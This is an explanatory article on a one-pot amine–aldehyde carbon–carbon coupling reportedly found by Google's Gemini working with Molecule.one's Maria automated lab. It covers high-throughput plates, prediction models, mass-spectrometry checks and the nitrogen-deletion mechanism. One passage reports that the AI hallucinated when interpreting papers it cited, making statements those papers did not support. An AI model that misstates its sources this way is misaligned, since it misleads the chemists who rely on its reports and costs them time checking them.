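# The chemical reaction found by Google's Gemini and Molecule.one's robotic laboratory

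## What was announced, and the chemistry needed to follow it

G-M1-001-RA is a chemical reaction that joins two common kinds of compound, an amine and an aldehyde, through a carbon–carbon bond in a single vessel. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, and Molecule.one, a chemistry company with offices in Warsaw and San Francisco, found it in 31 days, from October 2 to November 1, 2026. They connected Google's AI model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI and automated laboratory, and used the combined system to look for a useful new reaction. Nearly all of the 384 experiments in the project's best-known batch failed, and the working reaction came from later, smaller rounds.

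*Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the project, attributes the failure to two incompatible starting ingredients that were used together in almost all of the 384 experiments. Neither the AI nor the chemists had noticed the incompatibility beforehand. After the chemists found the problem and told the AI to replace one of the ingredients, 37 of 96 experiments worked, and then six of seven in one of the last runs. The companies call the project "near-autonomous", meaning that AI did most of the planning and analysis and people stepped in at some points.

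### The two companies

Piotr Byrski, Paweł Włodarczyk-Pruszyński and Stanisław Jastrzębski founded Molecule.one, and Byrski is its chief executive. Byrski and Włodarczyk-Pruszyński met at medical school, and both hold medical degrees. They wanted to bring advances in machine learning to chemistry but lacked the expertise, until someone in Byrski's network put them in touch with Jastrzębski. The three began work in 2018. A year later, Сизов writes, they were on stage in San Francisco at Startup Battlefield, TechCrunch's contest for young companies.

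Their early product was software, with no laboratory. *Announcing our investment in Molecule.one, which offers AI-powered synthesis design for chemists*, by the investor Sunfish Partners, describes a program in which a chemist draws a molecule and gets a plan for making it a couple of minutes later. The company was still working on this kind of planning in August 2023, when CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that supplies chemists with scientific information, announced a joint project with Molecule.one on computer-aided synthesis design (CAS, 2023).

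Planning software depends on records of past reactions, and the published record is patchy, partly because chemists seldom write up their failures. Molecule.one therefore decided to make its own. Its laboratory ran more than 200,000 tiny reactions in the twelve months to the end of October 2025, including 12,000 a week in the final month, according to Molecule.one (2025). In *TechBio Spotlight*, the newsletter writer igneousbio said the company was worth watching because it generates training data at scale.

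Byrski told XYZ's *The race to build the AI scientist* that a June 2024 roadmap scheduled the company's AI to make its first scientific discovery in the first quarter of 2026, and that they missed the date by a month. That discovery, an improvement to a known reaction called the Chan–Lam coupling, came from a project with OpenAI that the two companies announced in June 2026. The project with Google DeepMind began less than four months after that announcement, and this time the request was for something new.

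Molecule.one also has a commercial interest in how people read these results. In *Research Partnerships*, it offers licences for Maria to drug makers, biotechnology firms, AI developers and the contract manufacturers that develop and produce drugs for others, so a successful project with Google advertises the product. This doesn't discredit the chemistry, but it is a reason to look for the experimental numbers that support any adjective in the announcements.

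Google DeepMind provided the general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, which worked with Molecule.one's chemistry AI as a single system called Gemini-Maria. The robots and reaction data belonged to Molecule.one. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, on the trade site chemeurope.com, names the Google DeepMind Science team as Molecule.one's partner.

### The publications

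The main document is *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, a preprint on the chemistry server ChemRxiv. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before a journal publishes it. Сизов links to version 1, and Molecule.one's home page, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, lists it among the company's papers as work done with Google DeepMind.

Both companies published posts about the project in late November 2026. Molecule.one's home page gives November 30 as the date of its post, about a month after the last results came in. TechCrunch's report came out soon after the announcement, and the Ukrainian version appeared on December 2.

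### Molecules, bonds and reactions

A molecule is a group of atoms held together by chemical bonds. In the molecules discussed here, each bond is a pair of electrons that two neighbouring atoms share. Carbon forms four bonds, nitrogen usually three, oxygen two and hydrogen one, and a double bond counts as two. Because carbon has four bonds and joins readily to other carbon atoms, it forms the chains and rings that make up the frame of nearly every drug in pill form.

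Chemists draw a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. A reaction is then a short list of edits that remove or add lines. This representation is also useful to programmers, and a 2021 paper listed by Molecule.one models reactions as sequences of graph edits. The new process links the amine to the aldehyde through a nitrogen atom, then removes the nitrogen and joins the two carbons on either side of it.

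A reaction's substrates are the compounds that it changes into a product. A reagent is a substance that the chemist adds to bring about the change. In G-M1-001-RA, the substrates are the amine and the aldehyde.

An amine is a compound in which a nitrogen atom bonds to at least one carbon. The amines relevant here also have at least one hydrogen on the nitrogen, which can be replaced by another group. An aldehyde has a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen, a single bond to hydrogen and a single bond to the rest of the molecule. Vanillin, the main flavour compound in vanilla, is an aldehyde. Suppliers sell many different amines and aldehydes, and chemists have long joined the two by a standard reaction called reductive amination, which keeps the nitrogen in the product as the link between them.

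Yield is the amount of product a reaction gives, as a percentage of the most that the starting compounds could give. If they could make at most 100 milligrams of product and the chemist gets 60, the yield is 60 percent. Yields multiply over a sequence of steps, so three reactions at 70 percent each leave about 34 percent of what was possible. Chemists therefore care about the number of steps as well as the yield of each.

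Between steps, the chemist usually stops, separates the compound just formed from everything else in the flask, and starts again in a clean one. This takes time and solvent, and some of the compound is lost. In a one-pot process, all the steps happen one after another in the same vessel, without these separations. The companies asked Gemini-Maria for a one-pot process, a choice Сизов attributes to its lower cost.

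This saving requires everything in the vessel to be compatible, because whatever the chemist adds for the first step is still there during the second, along with any waste the first step produced. Two reactions that each work well alone can therefore fail together. Incompatible ingredients spoiled most of the 384 experiments, and they were an inherent risk of what the companies had asked for.

### Why scope matters, and why carbon–carbon bonds

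The scope of a reaction is the range of substrates on which it works. If a reaction was developed on one convenient pair of compounds, a chemist with a different pair needs to know whether it will work on those too, because real drug candidates carry many extra groups of atoms that may interfere.

In its June 2026 post on the Chan–Lam project, OpenAI described the problems that narrow scope causes. When a reaction gives low yields or too many by-products on a particular compound, chemists may have to drop a promising molecule or spend a long time finding another way to make it. They can test only the molecules they can make or obtain, so the available reactions limit which drugs they can try.

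When a reaction joins two substrates, the number of possible products is the number of usable substrates of one type multiplied by the number of the other. A reaction that works with any combination of ten amines and ten aldehydes can make 100 products, and one that works with a hundred of each can make 10,000. The real numbers will be lower, because some pairs will fail even when both substrates react well with other partners. Still, this multiplication shows why the designers of the 384 experiments tested different pairs of substrates instead of repeating one pair under many conditions. They were testing scope from the start, which in hindsight was early because they did not yet have a reaction that worked.

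Carbon–carbon bonds matter to drug makers because they form the frame of a molecule. Linking two parts through nitrogen is often easier, but an amine nitrogen tends to pick up a positive charge in the body, which affects how the compound dissolves, where it travels and what it sticks to. A chemist may or may not want these effects. Reductive amination links the two starting compounds only through nitrogen, so a way to join the same compounds through a carbon–carbon bond would give chemists a choice.

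Some evidence also suggests that drug companies adopt new carbon–carbon reactions quickly. Souza (2025), in *Applying active learning toward building a generalizable model for Ni photoredox cross*, points to the rapid adoption of reactions that join a carbon whose bonds lie in a plane, as in many rings, to a carbon with four single bonds, written C(sp3). The bonds of a C(sp3) carbon point towards the corners of a tetrahedron, so molecules rich in it are less flat. According to Souza, putting more of this carbon into drugs gives compounds with better properties and is associated with a higher success rate in clinical trials.

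That last link is a correlation, which gives no reason to expect that one extra C(sp3) atom would rescue a bad drug. The reactions that Souza worked on also start from different materials, compounds containing bromine, and use a nickel catalyst and light, but the demand for C(sp3) atoms is relevant to G-M1-001-RA too. Reductive amination turns the aldehyde's carbon into one with four single bonds, so the bond that G-M1-001-RA makes has a C(sp3) atom on at least that side. Because the reaction uses amines and aldehydes, it gives chemists a different set of starting materials from the bromides.

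The preprint makes a more specific case for the reaction's product. It says that the arrangement of atoms the reaction creates already occurs in many small-molecule drugs and drug candidates, and it takes this as a sign of commercial value. The argument is reasonable, but chemists must already have ways to make those drugs, so the value of a new method depends on whether it is shorter, cheaper or more widely applicable.

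### Hundreds of reactions on one plate

A chemist at a bench may set up a handful of reactions in a day, so testing scope across hundreds of pairs would take months. Molecule.one's laboratory therefore relies on high-throughput experimentation, which means running hundreds of very small reactions side by side.

The reactions take place in a plastic or glass plate about the size of a paperback book, with rows of small pits called wells that each serve as a separate reaction vessel. The two common formats have 96 wells, in 8 rows of 12, and 384 wells, in 16 rows of 24. Both have the same outer dimensions, so the same robots can handle either. The sizes of the project's two large rounds, 384 and 96, match these formats.

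A robot fills the wells according to a list, which may give every well a different combination of substrates and reagents. The volumes are measured in microliters, or millionths of a liter; a drop of water is about 50 microliters. After the reactions have run, instruments take a sample from each well, separate its compounds and weigh their molecules. Software then compares the results with the expected molecular weight of the planned product. At this scale, a success usually means that an instrument has detected the right product, before anyone has made it in quantity.

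Because the reactions use small volumes, little is lost when one fails. Molecule.one reported running 12,000 reactions a week in 2025, and at that rate a round of 384 uses about 3 percent of a week's capacity. OpenAI reported that its June project with Molecule.one used 10,080 reactions. The Gemini project used fewer than 500, counting the 384, the 96 and the final seven.

The method's weak point is that the wells on a plate are rarely independent. To compare substrates fairly, the planner holds the other ingredients constant, so a mistake in one of them repeats in every well. A 384-well plate of this sort may therefore provide little more information than a single flask about whether the reaction works at all. The first large round of the Gemini project came close to this.

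## How Gemini, Maria and the robotic laboratory work together

Filling a plate is one step in a cycle that starts with a written request and ends with a plan for the next plate. In this cycle, Gemini 4 Argon works with Maria, which has three parts, according to Molecule.one's home page. Maria AI is a group of chemistry models inside an agentic framework, which is software that lets models carry out multi-step tasks and use tools. Maria Lab is the automated laboratory that Maria AI directs, and Maria Data is the record of the reactions run there.

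The table below shows one cycle, combining Сизов's account of the Gemini project with the list of functions in Molecule.one's *Autonomous chemistry AI research with Maria™*.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The companies' wish for a useful new reaction | A written brief with some suggestions | Staff |
| Literature search | The brief and published papers | Relevant known chemistry | Gemini-Maria |
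| Proposals and ranking | Known chemistry and the limits in the brief | One idea and a detailed plan | Gemini-Maria |
| Plate design | The plan | A list of what goes into each well | Maria AI, with corrections by chemists |
| Robot instructions | The list | Commands for the robots | Maria AI |
| Reactions | Commands and dissolved compounds | A plate of reaction mixtures | Maria Lab |
| Measurement | A sample from each well | Raw readings from the instruments | Maria Lab |
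| Analysis | The readings | Identified products and estimated yields | Maria AI |
| Next plan | The results, with the chemists' own findings | A new set of experiments | Gemini-Maria and chemists |

### From a request to a plan

The staff wrote the brief much as a professor advises a graduate student, according to Сизов. They asked for several new ideas, required a one-pot process and suggested directions, for example that promising new reagents might make a new reaction possible. Three days later Gemini-Maria produced an idea and a detailed plan for testing it. Сизов credits the idea and the plan to the combined system, so it is unclear how much came from Gemini and how much from Maria AI.

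The plan drew on published papers, and the AI's use of them was one of the weaker steps. The team found that the AI had hallucinated when interpreting papers it cited, making plausible statements that the papers did not support. A chemist has to read the paper to catch such an error, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

Ranking the proposals means balancing novelty against the chance of success. An idea close to known chemistry will probably work but adds little, while one far from it may be new only because it is impossible. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, Jastrzębski describes how the company handled this in its earlier project with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model ranked its own proposals by criteria such as tractability and novelty, then chemists reviewed the shortlist and steered the next phase.

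### Why a general model needs chemistry models

A general language model suits the early steps because it can work from a request as loose as "find a useful new reaction", connect papers from different fields and write a plan in ordinary language. It is less reliable on the details of how molecules react. Jastrzębski writes that GPT-5.4's explanations of how a reaction might proceed were plausible but sometimes unclear or simplistic.

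Part of the trouble is the data such models learn from. In *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction*, Sadowski, Sztukiewicz and colleagues write that organic chemistry lacks the large, unbiased data sets that structural biology has. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. Chemists have no equivalent for reactions, and even training on every chemistry journal would give a model very few examples of failed ones.

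Chemistry models have roughly the opposite strengths to general models. A typical one takes a description of a reaction and returns a number, such as the probability that the reaction will work. It can check many candidate reactions quickly, but it can't discuss a brief or read a paper. Molecule.one's models have learned from failed reactions as well as successful ones. When the two kinds of model are paired, the general model suggests ideas and the chemistry models help sort them.

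### Predicting whether a reaction will work

*An overview of reaction outcome prediction with physics-based and data-driven methods* (Joung, Casetti and colleagues, 2026) describes predicting reaction outcomes as a longstanding challenge. Physics-based methods use the behaviour of atoms and electrons to calculate how a reaction should proceed. Data-driven methods, into which Molecule.one has put most of its effort, predict outcomes from patterns in past reactions.

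Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) describes a 2024 test of the company's models on the Suzuki coupling, a widely used reaction that joins two carbon atoms with a palladium catalyst. The models and three organic chemists with doctorates predicted which of 100 couplings would reach a yield above 10 percent. The company then counted the successes in the half that each had rated most promising. The chemists were right 60 percent of the time and the models 87.1 percent, while random picks would have been right 50 percent of the time.

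Before the test, Molecule.one removed from the training data every reaction that used any of the tested building blocks, so the models couldn't succeed by remembering how a particular compound had behaved. 87.1 percent isn't a whole number of successes out of 50, so it is presumably an average over several models or runs. Even so, a gap of 27 percentage points is probably too wide to be due to luck.

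It is less clear why the models did better than the chemists. Molecule.one trained them on reactions from its own laboratory, which uses only a few sets of conditions, so some of their advantage may be specific to reactions run on its plates. That would help in planning the laboratory's next plate but would be less useful elsewhere. The company calls the models' grasp of reactivity "superhuman", but 100 examples of one familiar reaction are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

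Models trained only on Molecule.one's own data later planned a collection of compounds for a biotechnology firm, a task closer to everyday use, and 90 percent of the syntheses succeeded. The company gives no success rate for chemists planning the same compounds, so it is difficult to say how much the models helped.

On October 19, 2026, in the middle of the Gemini project, Molecule.one claimed in a post that Maria predicts reaction outcomes "up to 3×" more accurately than GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI. The company was testing its own product, and its home page gives the figure without the measure used to calculate it. "Up to" also implies that 3× was the best of several results.

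The threefold figure is unlikely to be a ratio of correct answers on a test like the Suzuki one. Random picks score 50 percent there, so even a perfect model could be three times as accurate as GPT-6 Astra only if Astra did worse than chance. The figure could be a ratio of errors in predicted yields. The size of the errors would then matter as much as the ratio, because an error of 30 percentage points instead of 10 might change a chemist's choice, but an error of 3 instead of 1 probably wouldn't.

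Some lead for Maria AI over Gemini would be unsurprising, since Maria AI has specialised models and a private record of reactions to learn from. Such a lead would also support pairing Gemini with Maria instead of using Gemini alone.

### Filtering out reactions that make no sense

Molecule.one has also built models that check whether a proposed reaction is chemically reasonable. Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, developed them for retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a wanted molecule to compounds that a chemist can buy. A program called a generator proposes each backward step, and some of its proposals are impossible. Their system, RetroTrim, uses an ensemble of three scoring models to remove these, combining their judgements in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

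The most important scorer is Reaction Prior, a language model trained on reactions written as text. Its training set and those of the other models came from a commercial database, which left about 4 million reactions after cleaning. Reaction Prior combines three numbers:

score = (whole reaction) × (intended site)^1.5 × (changing atoms)^2.5

The term for the whole reaction is high when the reaction resembles those in the training data. The term for the intended site compares the chance of a reaction there with the chance of one elsewhere in the molecule. The term for the changing atoms reflects the model's confidence about the atoms whose bonds change, which chemists pay special attention to. The exponents are adjustable weights, and the team found these values reasonable for drug-like molecules.

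Reaction Graph Plausibility works on molecules drawn as graphs. Sadowski and colleagues trained it to tell real reactions from fake ones made by applying the rules of known reactions at random. The remaining scorer counts the reactions in the database that have the same pattern of bond changes as the proposed step. RetroTrim keeps a step only if both models score it above a threshold and the database contains at least one precedent. The team made the thresholds as strict as it could while still finding routes for at least 90 percent of the target molecules.

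For the test, the team chose 32 drug-like molecules with no close relatives in the literature. PhD chemists rated every step of the top route from each system on a four-level scale: safe bet, worthwhile, rather not, or nonsense. Each route received the rating of its worst step.

Without any scorer, the generator found routes for all 32 molecules, but some contained nonsense. Adding Reaction Prior alone eliminated the nonsense but also some good routes. The full ensemble recovered many of those routes without bringing back any nonsense, and it produced more safe bets than any other system in the test. RetroChimera, the best of the outside systems, failed on more than a quarter of the molecules.

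Finding no nonsense in about 30 routes is a good result, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 10 percent. The chemists judged the routes without running them, and all the authors work at Molecule.one. The authors did release the 32 molecules, so others can repeat the comparison. An entry based on this approach also won a $1 million competition held by the company Standard Industries, which is some outside support. The finalists had to plan routes live for molecules they had not seen before, and in a passage that Molecule.one quotes, the organisers singled out the entry's relative lack of hallucinations.

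This filter suits route planning better than the search for a new reaction, because it rejects any step without a precedent, and a new kind of bond change has none. As an example of nonsense, Sadowski and colleagues give a step that would need a new method, which "typically entails a multi-month research program". The Gemini project aimed to do this kind of work in a month. G-M1-001-RA partly avoids the problem of missing precedents because it combines two changes that chemists had made before, so a search for each one separately would find precedents.

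It is harder to predict whether both changes can happen in the same vessel. Reaction Prior takes only the substrates and the product as input, so it has little information about whether two other ingredients are incompatible. This limitation probably applied to the incompatible pair in the 384 experiments, because the substrates varied from well to well while the pair stayed the same. However, Maria AI may have used newer models by October 2026.

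### From the plan to the plate

Plate design turns the plan into a list of what goes into each well. Сизов reports that Maria AI took 30 minutes to work out the 384 experiments, and the chemists then adjusted the plan.

The design has to fit what the machines can do. Jastrzębski writes that in the GPT-5.4 project, the model had to account for dosing, stock solution concentrations, solubility and whether the instruments could read the result. Most of these limits come from the small volumes. A pipetting robot moves liquids, so every solid must first be dissolved in a solvent that does not disturb the reaction. The solution must also be concentrated enough for the required dose to fit in the well. GPT-5.4 dropped some plausible-looking ideas because they were awkward to run or hard to interpret, so the equipment influences which chemistry the AI proposes.

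Molecule.one runs most of its reactions in 96-well plates, in volumes of 10 to 100 microliters (100 microliters is about two drops). It uses simple commercial robots, including some made by Opentrons, and has modified some of its equipment. In October 2025, the laboratory reached 12,000 reactions a week, enough to fill 125 plates. Its total for the preceding year works out to about 4,000 a week.

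Molecule.one now gives the higher figure as the laboratory's capacity. It says it has 40 million data points from 400,000 reactions, or about 100 per reaction.

Molecule.one estimates that small volumes and cheap robots let it run about ten times as many reactions for the same money as comparable efforts. It used this advantage to test a wide range of compounds under only a few sets of conditions. The building blocks were about 100 times more diverse than in other high-throughput studies of the time. A model can learn a lot from such data about which compounds react under familiar conditions, but less about what happens when the reagents change. A search for a new reaction often depends on changing the reagents.

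In Sizov's version of the TechCrunch interview, Byrski said that conventional laboratories are designed around people. When a company automates one part, it finds a bottleneck next to it, so the overall gain is small. Molecule.one therefore designed its laboratory for AI models to use, an idea that Byrski said had sounded very strange four years earlier.

### How the instruments find the product

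After the reactions have run, Maria Lab analyses a sample from each well by liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry. In liquid chromatography, a pump pushes the dissolved sample through a narrow tube packed with fine particles. Some compounds stick to the particles more than others, so the compounds come out at different times. A detector measures how much ultraviolet light each compound absorbs as it passes. The readings form a series of peaks, and a larger peak usually means more of the compound. The mass spectrometer gives the molecules an electric charge and measures their mass relative to that charge.

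Measuring mass is a useful test for G-M1-001-RA because removing the nitrogen changes a molecule's mass by a known amount. Benzylamine, a simple amine, and benzaldehyde, a simple aldehyde, illustrate this, though the example isn't from the project. Reductive amination would join them into a molecule with a mass of about 197 units, where a hydrogen atom has a mass of about one. Removing the nitrogen and its attached hydrogen would reduce the mass to 182.

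A compound of 197 units in the well would therefore suggest that only the first half of the process had worked, while one of 182 units would suggest that both halves had. The first large round of the Gemini project got only halfway, producing some promising intermediate products that still contained the nitrogen.

A matching mass does not prove that the well contains the right compound. If a new bond forms in the wrong place, the product can be an isomer of the expected compound, with the same atoms joined in a different order and therefore the same mass. Chromatography often separates isomers, but chemists still have to work out which peak belongs to which isomer. They usually do this by making more of the compound, purifying it and examining it by nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms are connected.

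Chemists can also tell isomers apart by tandem mass spectrometry, which breaks the molecules up and weighs the pieces. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha et al., 2026) uses Antigravity, Google's software for working with AI agents, to connect Gemini to established programs for interpreting these measurements. As in Gemini-Maria, a general model reasons about chemistry and specialist tools do the calculations. Google DeepMind published the paper on November 25, after the experiments with Molecule.one had ended.

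The instruments can also miss a product that is present. Many mass spectrometers of this type charge a molecule by attaching a hydrogen ion to it, and an amine nitrogen holds that ion well. G-M1-001-RA removes this nitrogen. Many drug-like molecules have another atom that can hold the ion, but without one, the product may give a much weaker signal than the intermediate, and a successful reaction could be mistaken for a failed one.

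Yields from this kind of measurement are estimates. Compounds can differ greatly in how much ultraviolet light they absorb, so peaks of equal size may represent different amounts. Chemists normally correct for this with a pure sample of the product, which they don't have when thousands of products are new. Molecule.one found that commercial software could not handle such varied compounds accurately, so it trained its own models to label the peaks and estimate the yields. It believes these models are more accurate than anything on the market. Any consistent error in the estimates would carry over to Maria's predictions, because the prediction models are trained on them.

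### What people still do

Molecule.one calls Maria Lab a "dark" laboratory, a term for one that can run without people in the room. But a post from September 29, 2026, listed on the company's home page, is titled *How does it feel to run a laboratory used mainly by an AI?*, which implies that people run it. Simple robots like the company's also tend to need someone to prepare solutions, load plates and clear faults, unless other machines do it. Aleksander Szkółka, a chemist at the company, said in 2025 that he and his colleagues often set up more reactions in a day than he had previously set up in five years.

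People also do much of the work at the start and end of the cycle. Byrski told R&D World that in the GPT-5.4 project, scientists using Maria wrote the prompts, and chemists later repeated representative reactions by hand on a larger scale. In the Gemini project, staff wrote the brief, corrected the plate design and ran several experiments themselves before the next automated round.

Molecule.one advertises Maria's analysis as fully automated, with no need for human analytical chemists. That claim covers identifying what is in a well, not explaining why a reaction failed. After the first large round, Maria AI analysed the results, but the chemists had to test the products themselves to find the two incompatible ingredients.

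## The reaction: joining two molecules and removing the nitrogen between them

An amine and an aldehyde react readily, but the bond forms between nitrogen and carbon. The amine's nitrogen has a lone pair, two electrons that aren't part of any bond. The aldehyde's oxygen pulls electrons away from the carbon next to it, so the nitrogen attaches to that carbon. The amine's own carbon atoms have no lone pair, so they don't react.

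Chemists who want a carbon–carbon bond instead have usually had to start from something other than the amine. A textbook route to bibenzyl, a molecule with two benzene rings joined by two carbons, begins with benzyl bromide. The chemist turns it into a phosphorus compound, joins that to benzaldehyde to make a carbon–carbon double bond, and then adds hydrogen to that bond. This route doesn't use any of the thousands of amines already available.

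G-M1-001-RA uses nitrogen as a temporary link between two molecules. Molecule.one describes it as "one-pot reductive amination and nitrogen deletion", and the RA in the name presumably stands for reductive amination. The starting amines are primary, so the nitrogen is bonded to one carbon and two hydrogens. A secondary amine has two carbons and one hydrogen on the nitrogen, and a tertiary amine has three carbons and no hydrogen. The process depends on stopping at the secondary amine before removing the nitrogen.

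### Reductive amination

In the first half of reductive amination, the amine's nitrogen attaches to the aldehyde's carbon. The aldehyde's oxygen leaves with two hydrogens as water, and a double bond forms between carbon and nitrogen. The product is an imine. With R and R′ standing for the rest of each molecule, the change is:

R–NH₂ + O=CH–R′ → R–N=CH–R′ + H₂O

This reaction can run backwards, since water splits an imine into the amine and aldehyde it came from, so chemists often remove the water or let the next reaction use up the imine as it forms. A little acid helps the oxygen leave, but too much slows the reaction, because a hydrogen ion attaches to the amine's lone pair and the nitrogen can no longer attack the aldehyde.

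A reducing agent then adds hydrogen to the double bond, which gives a secondary amine:

R–N=CH–R′ + 2 H → R–NH–CH₂–R′

Master Organic Chemistry's *Reductive Amination* (2017) gives sodium borohydride as a familiar reducing agent for this purpose. It delivers hydride, a hydrogen atom with an extra electron, to the imine's carbon, and the nitrogen picks up its hydrogen from the surroundings. But sodium borohydride also reduces aldehydes to alcohols, which can't form imines. Chemists get around this by letting the imine form before adding sodium borohydride, or by using a milder borohydride, such as sodium triacetoxyborohydride, that reacts much faster with imines than with aldehydes.

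The older way to put a carbon group on an amine is alkylation, in which the amine displaces a bromide or similar group from a carbon atom. The product is still an amine, so it can react again. Master Organic Chemistry explains that reductive amination is easier to control because an imine forms only once, while alkylation can happen several times on the same nitrogen.

A secondary amine can still react with another molecule of aldehyde, usually more slowly, and the reducing agent then turns the result into a tertiary amine. In ordinary reductive amination, this lowers the yield somewhat. In G-M1-001-RA, the tertiary amine also can't lose its nitrogen if the deletion works like the published ones, because those need a hydrogen on the nitrogen and a tertiary amine has none.

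### Nitrogen deletion

Removing an atom from a molecule's framework is a form of skeletal editing, which also includes adding atoms to it and swapping one for another. *Chemists achieve breakthrough*, a news report on chemeurope.com, contrasts this approach with more than a century of building molecules bond by bond. To test a version of a drug candidate with one atom fewer in its core, a medicinal chemist often has to restart the synthesis from the beginning. A suitable edit would produce that version from the existing compound.

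According to Сизов, the preprint calls this kind of precise change the "holy grail" of organic chemistry. The phrase fits the editing of a finished, complicated molecule better than it fits G-M1-001-RA. In this reaction, the nitrogen becomes part of the framework in the first step and leaves in the second, so nobody is altering a molecule that was hard to make. The chemistry of removal may be the same, but the practical use is closer to that of an ordinary coupling reaction, which joins two simple compounds into a larger one.

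Chemists had known for decades that a molecule could lose a pair of nitrogen atoms as nitrogen gas and form a carbon–carbon bond where the pair had been. But an ordinary amine has only one nitrogen, and attaching a second in the right way took extra steps or unpleasant reagents. In 2021, Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago reported in *Nature* a reagent that did this directly with ordinary secondary amines. The reagent is an anomeric amide, a compound in which a nitrogen atom carries two oxygen-containing groups that make the nitrogen unusually open to attack.

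The reaction proceeds as follows:

1. The secondary amine's lone pair attacks the nitrogen of the reagent and pushes off one of the oxygen-containing groups. The two nitrogens are now bonded to each other.
2. The rest of the reagent breaks away, leaving an isodiazene. In this short-lived compound, one nitrogen holds both carbon fragments and the other nitrogen hangs off it by a double bond.
3. The isodiazene breaks both of its carbon–nitrogen bonds and releases the two nitrogens as nitrogen gas.
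4. Each carbon fragment is left with one unpaired electron, which makes it a radical. The two radicals meet and share their electrons in a new carbon–carbon bond.

The bond between the atoms in nitrogen gas is one of the strongest in chemistry, so forming it releases a lot of energy. The gas also bubbles away. For these reasons, this step doesn't run backwards, unlike the formation of the imine.

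Radicals are usually hard to control, but Levin's group found that these two couple so quickly that the two halves of one amine molecule join to each other. Nitrogen deletion can therefore combine two different fragments, A and B, without producing large amounts of A–A and B–B. If the radicals drifted apart and paired at random, equal numbers of A and B would give a quarter A–A, half A–B and a quarter B–B.

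Two other groups reported nitrogen deletions in the same year. Andrey Antonchick's group supplied the second nitrogen with an iodine-based reagent and an ammonia source, and shrank five-membered rings containing nitrogen into four-membered rings made only of carbon. Hongjian Lu's group in Nanjing attached a sulfur-containing azide group to the amine and heated the product until the nitrogen left. Because the overall change doesn't depend on one particular reagent, a search for new conditions, such as the one Gemini-Maria carried out, had several possible places to start.

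### Which substrates suit the reaction

The published deletions work best when at least one of the two radicals is relatively stable. A radical on a carbon next to a benzene ring (a benzylic position) is more stable than one on an ordinary carbon chain because its unpaired electron can spread over the ring.

Pulling a hydrogen atom off a carbon also leaves a radical, so the energy required is a rough measure of the difference. It is about 90 kilocalories per mole for the methyl group of toluene, which is benzylic, about 101 for ethane, and about 113 for a hydrogen directly on a benzene ring. The benzene value is the highest because the unpaired electron left behind sits in the plane of the ring, where the ring's electrons can't stabilize it.

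When neither radical is stable, the isodiazene loses its nitrogen more slowly, so it can first rearrange into a hydrazone, which keeps both nitrogens, or react with another isodiazene. The chemist then gets a mixture with little of the intended product.

The table gives the expected outcomes for four pairs of primary amines and aldehydes, based on how isodiazenes usually behave. The pairs are illustrations, not results from the project.

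| Amine | Aldehyde | Position of the two radicals | Expected ease of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzylamine | Benzaldehyde | Both benzylic | Good |
| Benzylamine | Butanal, a four-carbon chain | One benzylic, one on a chain | Often workable |
| Butylamine, a four-carbon chain | Butanal | Both on chains | Poor |
| Aniline, with nitrogen directly on a benzene ring | Benzaldehyde | One on the ring itself, one benzylic | Very poor |

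Reductive amination works well with a different range of compounds than the deletion does. Aniline, for instance, easily forms an imine with benzaldehyde, and the reducing agent readily turns this into a secondary amine, but the deletion would then fail. Chemists have many lists of amines and aldehydes that work well in reductive amination, but these lists overstate the scope of the combined process. A new reagent might widen that scope, but it would have to deal with the unstable radicals or avoid forming them.

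Radicals also affect the three-dimensional shape of the product. Many drugs contain a carbon atom attached to four different groups, which can be arranged in a left-handed or right-handed form, and often only one form has the desired effect. If the amine's nitrogen is attached to such a carbon, breaking the bond leaves a radical that can flatten and form its new bond from either side. An amine that starts in only one form may then give a mixture of both. This would matter less for products like bibenzyl, which have no such carbon.

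### A worked example

Benzylamine and benzaldehyde, the pair used earlier to illustrate the mass measurements, can also illustrate both steps of the reaction. Each molecule has a benzene ring with one carbon attached.

| Stage | Compound | Formula | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amine | Benzylamine | C₇H₉N | 107.2 |
| Starting aldehyde | Benzaldehyde | C₇H₆O | 106.1 |
| After losing water (18.0) | Imine | C₁₄H₁₃N | 195.3 |
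| After gaining two hydrogens (2.0) | Dibenzylamine | C₁₄H₁₅N | 197.3 |
| After losing NH (15.0) | Bibenzyl | C₁₄H₁₄ | 182.3 |

Dibenzylamine has a carbon–nitrogen–carbon chain between its two rings, while bibenzyl has two carbons bonded directly to each other. One of those carbons came from the amine and the other from the aldehyde.

The drop of 15.0 is the combined mass of dibenzylamine's nitrogen atom (14.0) and the hydrogen attached to it (1.0). The hydrogen leaves as the isodiazene forms. The nitrogen gas that escapes has a mass of 28.0 because it also contains a nitrogen atom from the reagent.

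At full yield, 107 milligrams of benzylamine and 106 milligrams of benzaldehyde would give 182 milligrams of bibenzyl. If the reductive amination had a yield of 85 percent and the deletion 70 percent, the overall yield would be just under 60 percent, or about 108 milligrams. A 100-microliter well on a plate, with each substrate at a common concentration of 0.1 moles per liter, could produce at most 1.8 milligrams.

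Besides showing whether the deletion worked, the masses can point to other failures:

| Compound found | Mass | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Benzyl alcohol | 108.1 | The reducing agent reached the aldehyde before the amine did |
| Imine | 195.3 | The reduction did not finish |
| Dibenzylamine | 197.3 | Reductive amination worked but the deletion did not |
| Tribenzylamine | 287.4 | The secondary amine reacted with more aldehyde |
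| Toluene | 92.1 | The deletion reagent attacked leftover benzylamine |

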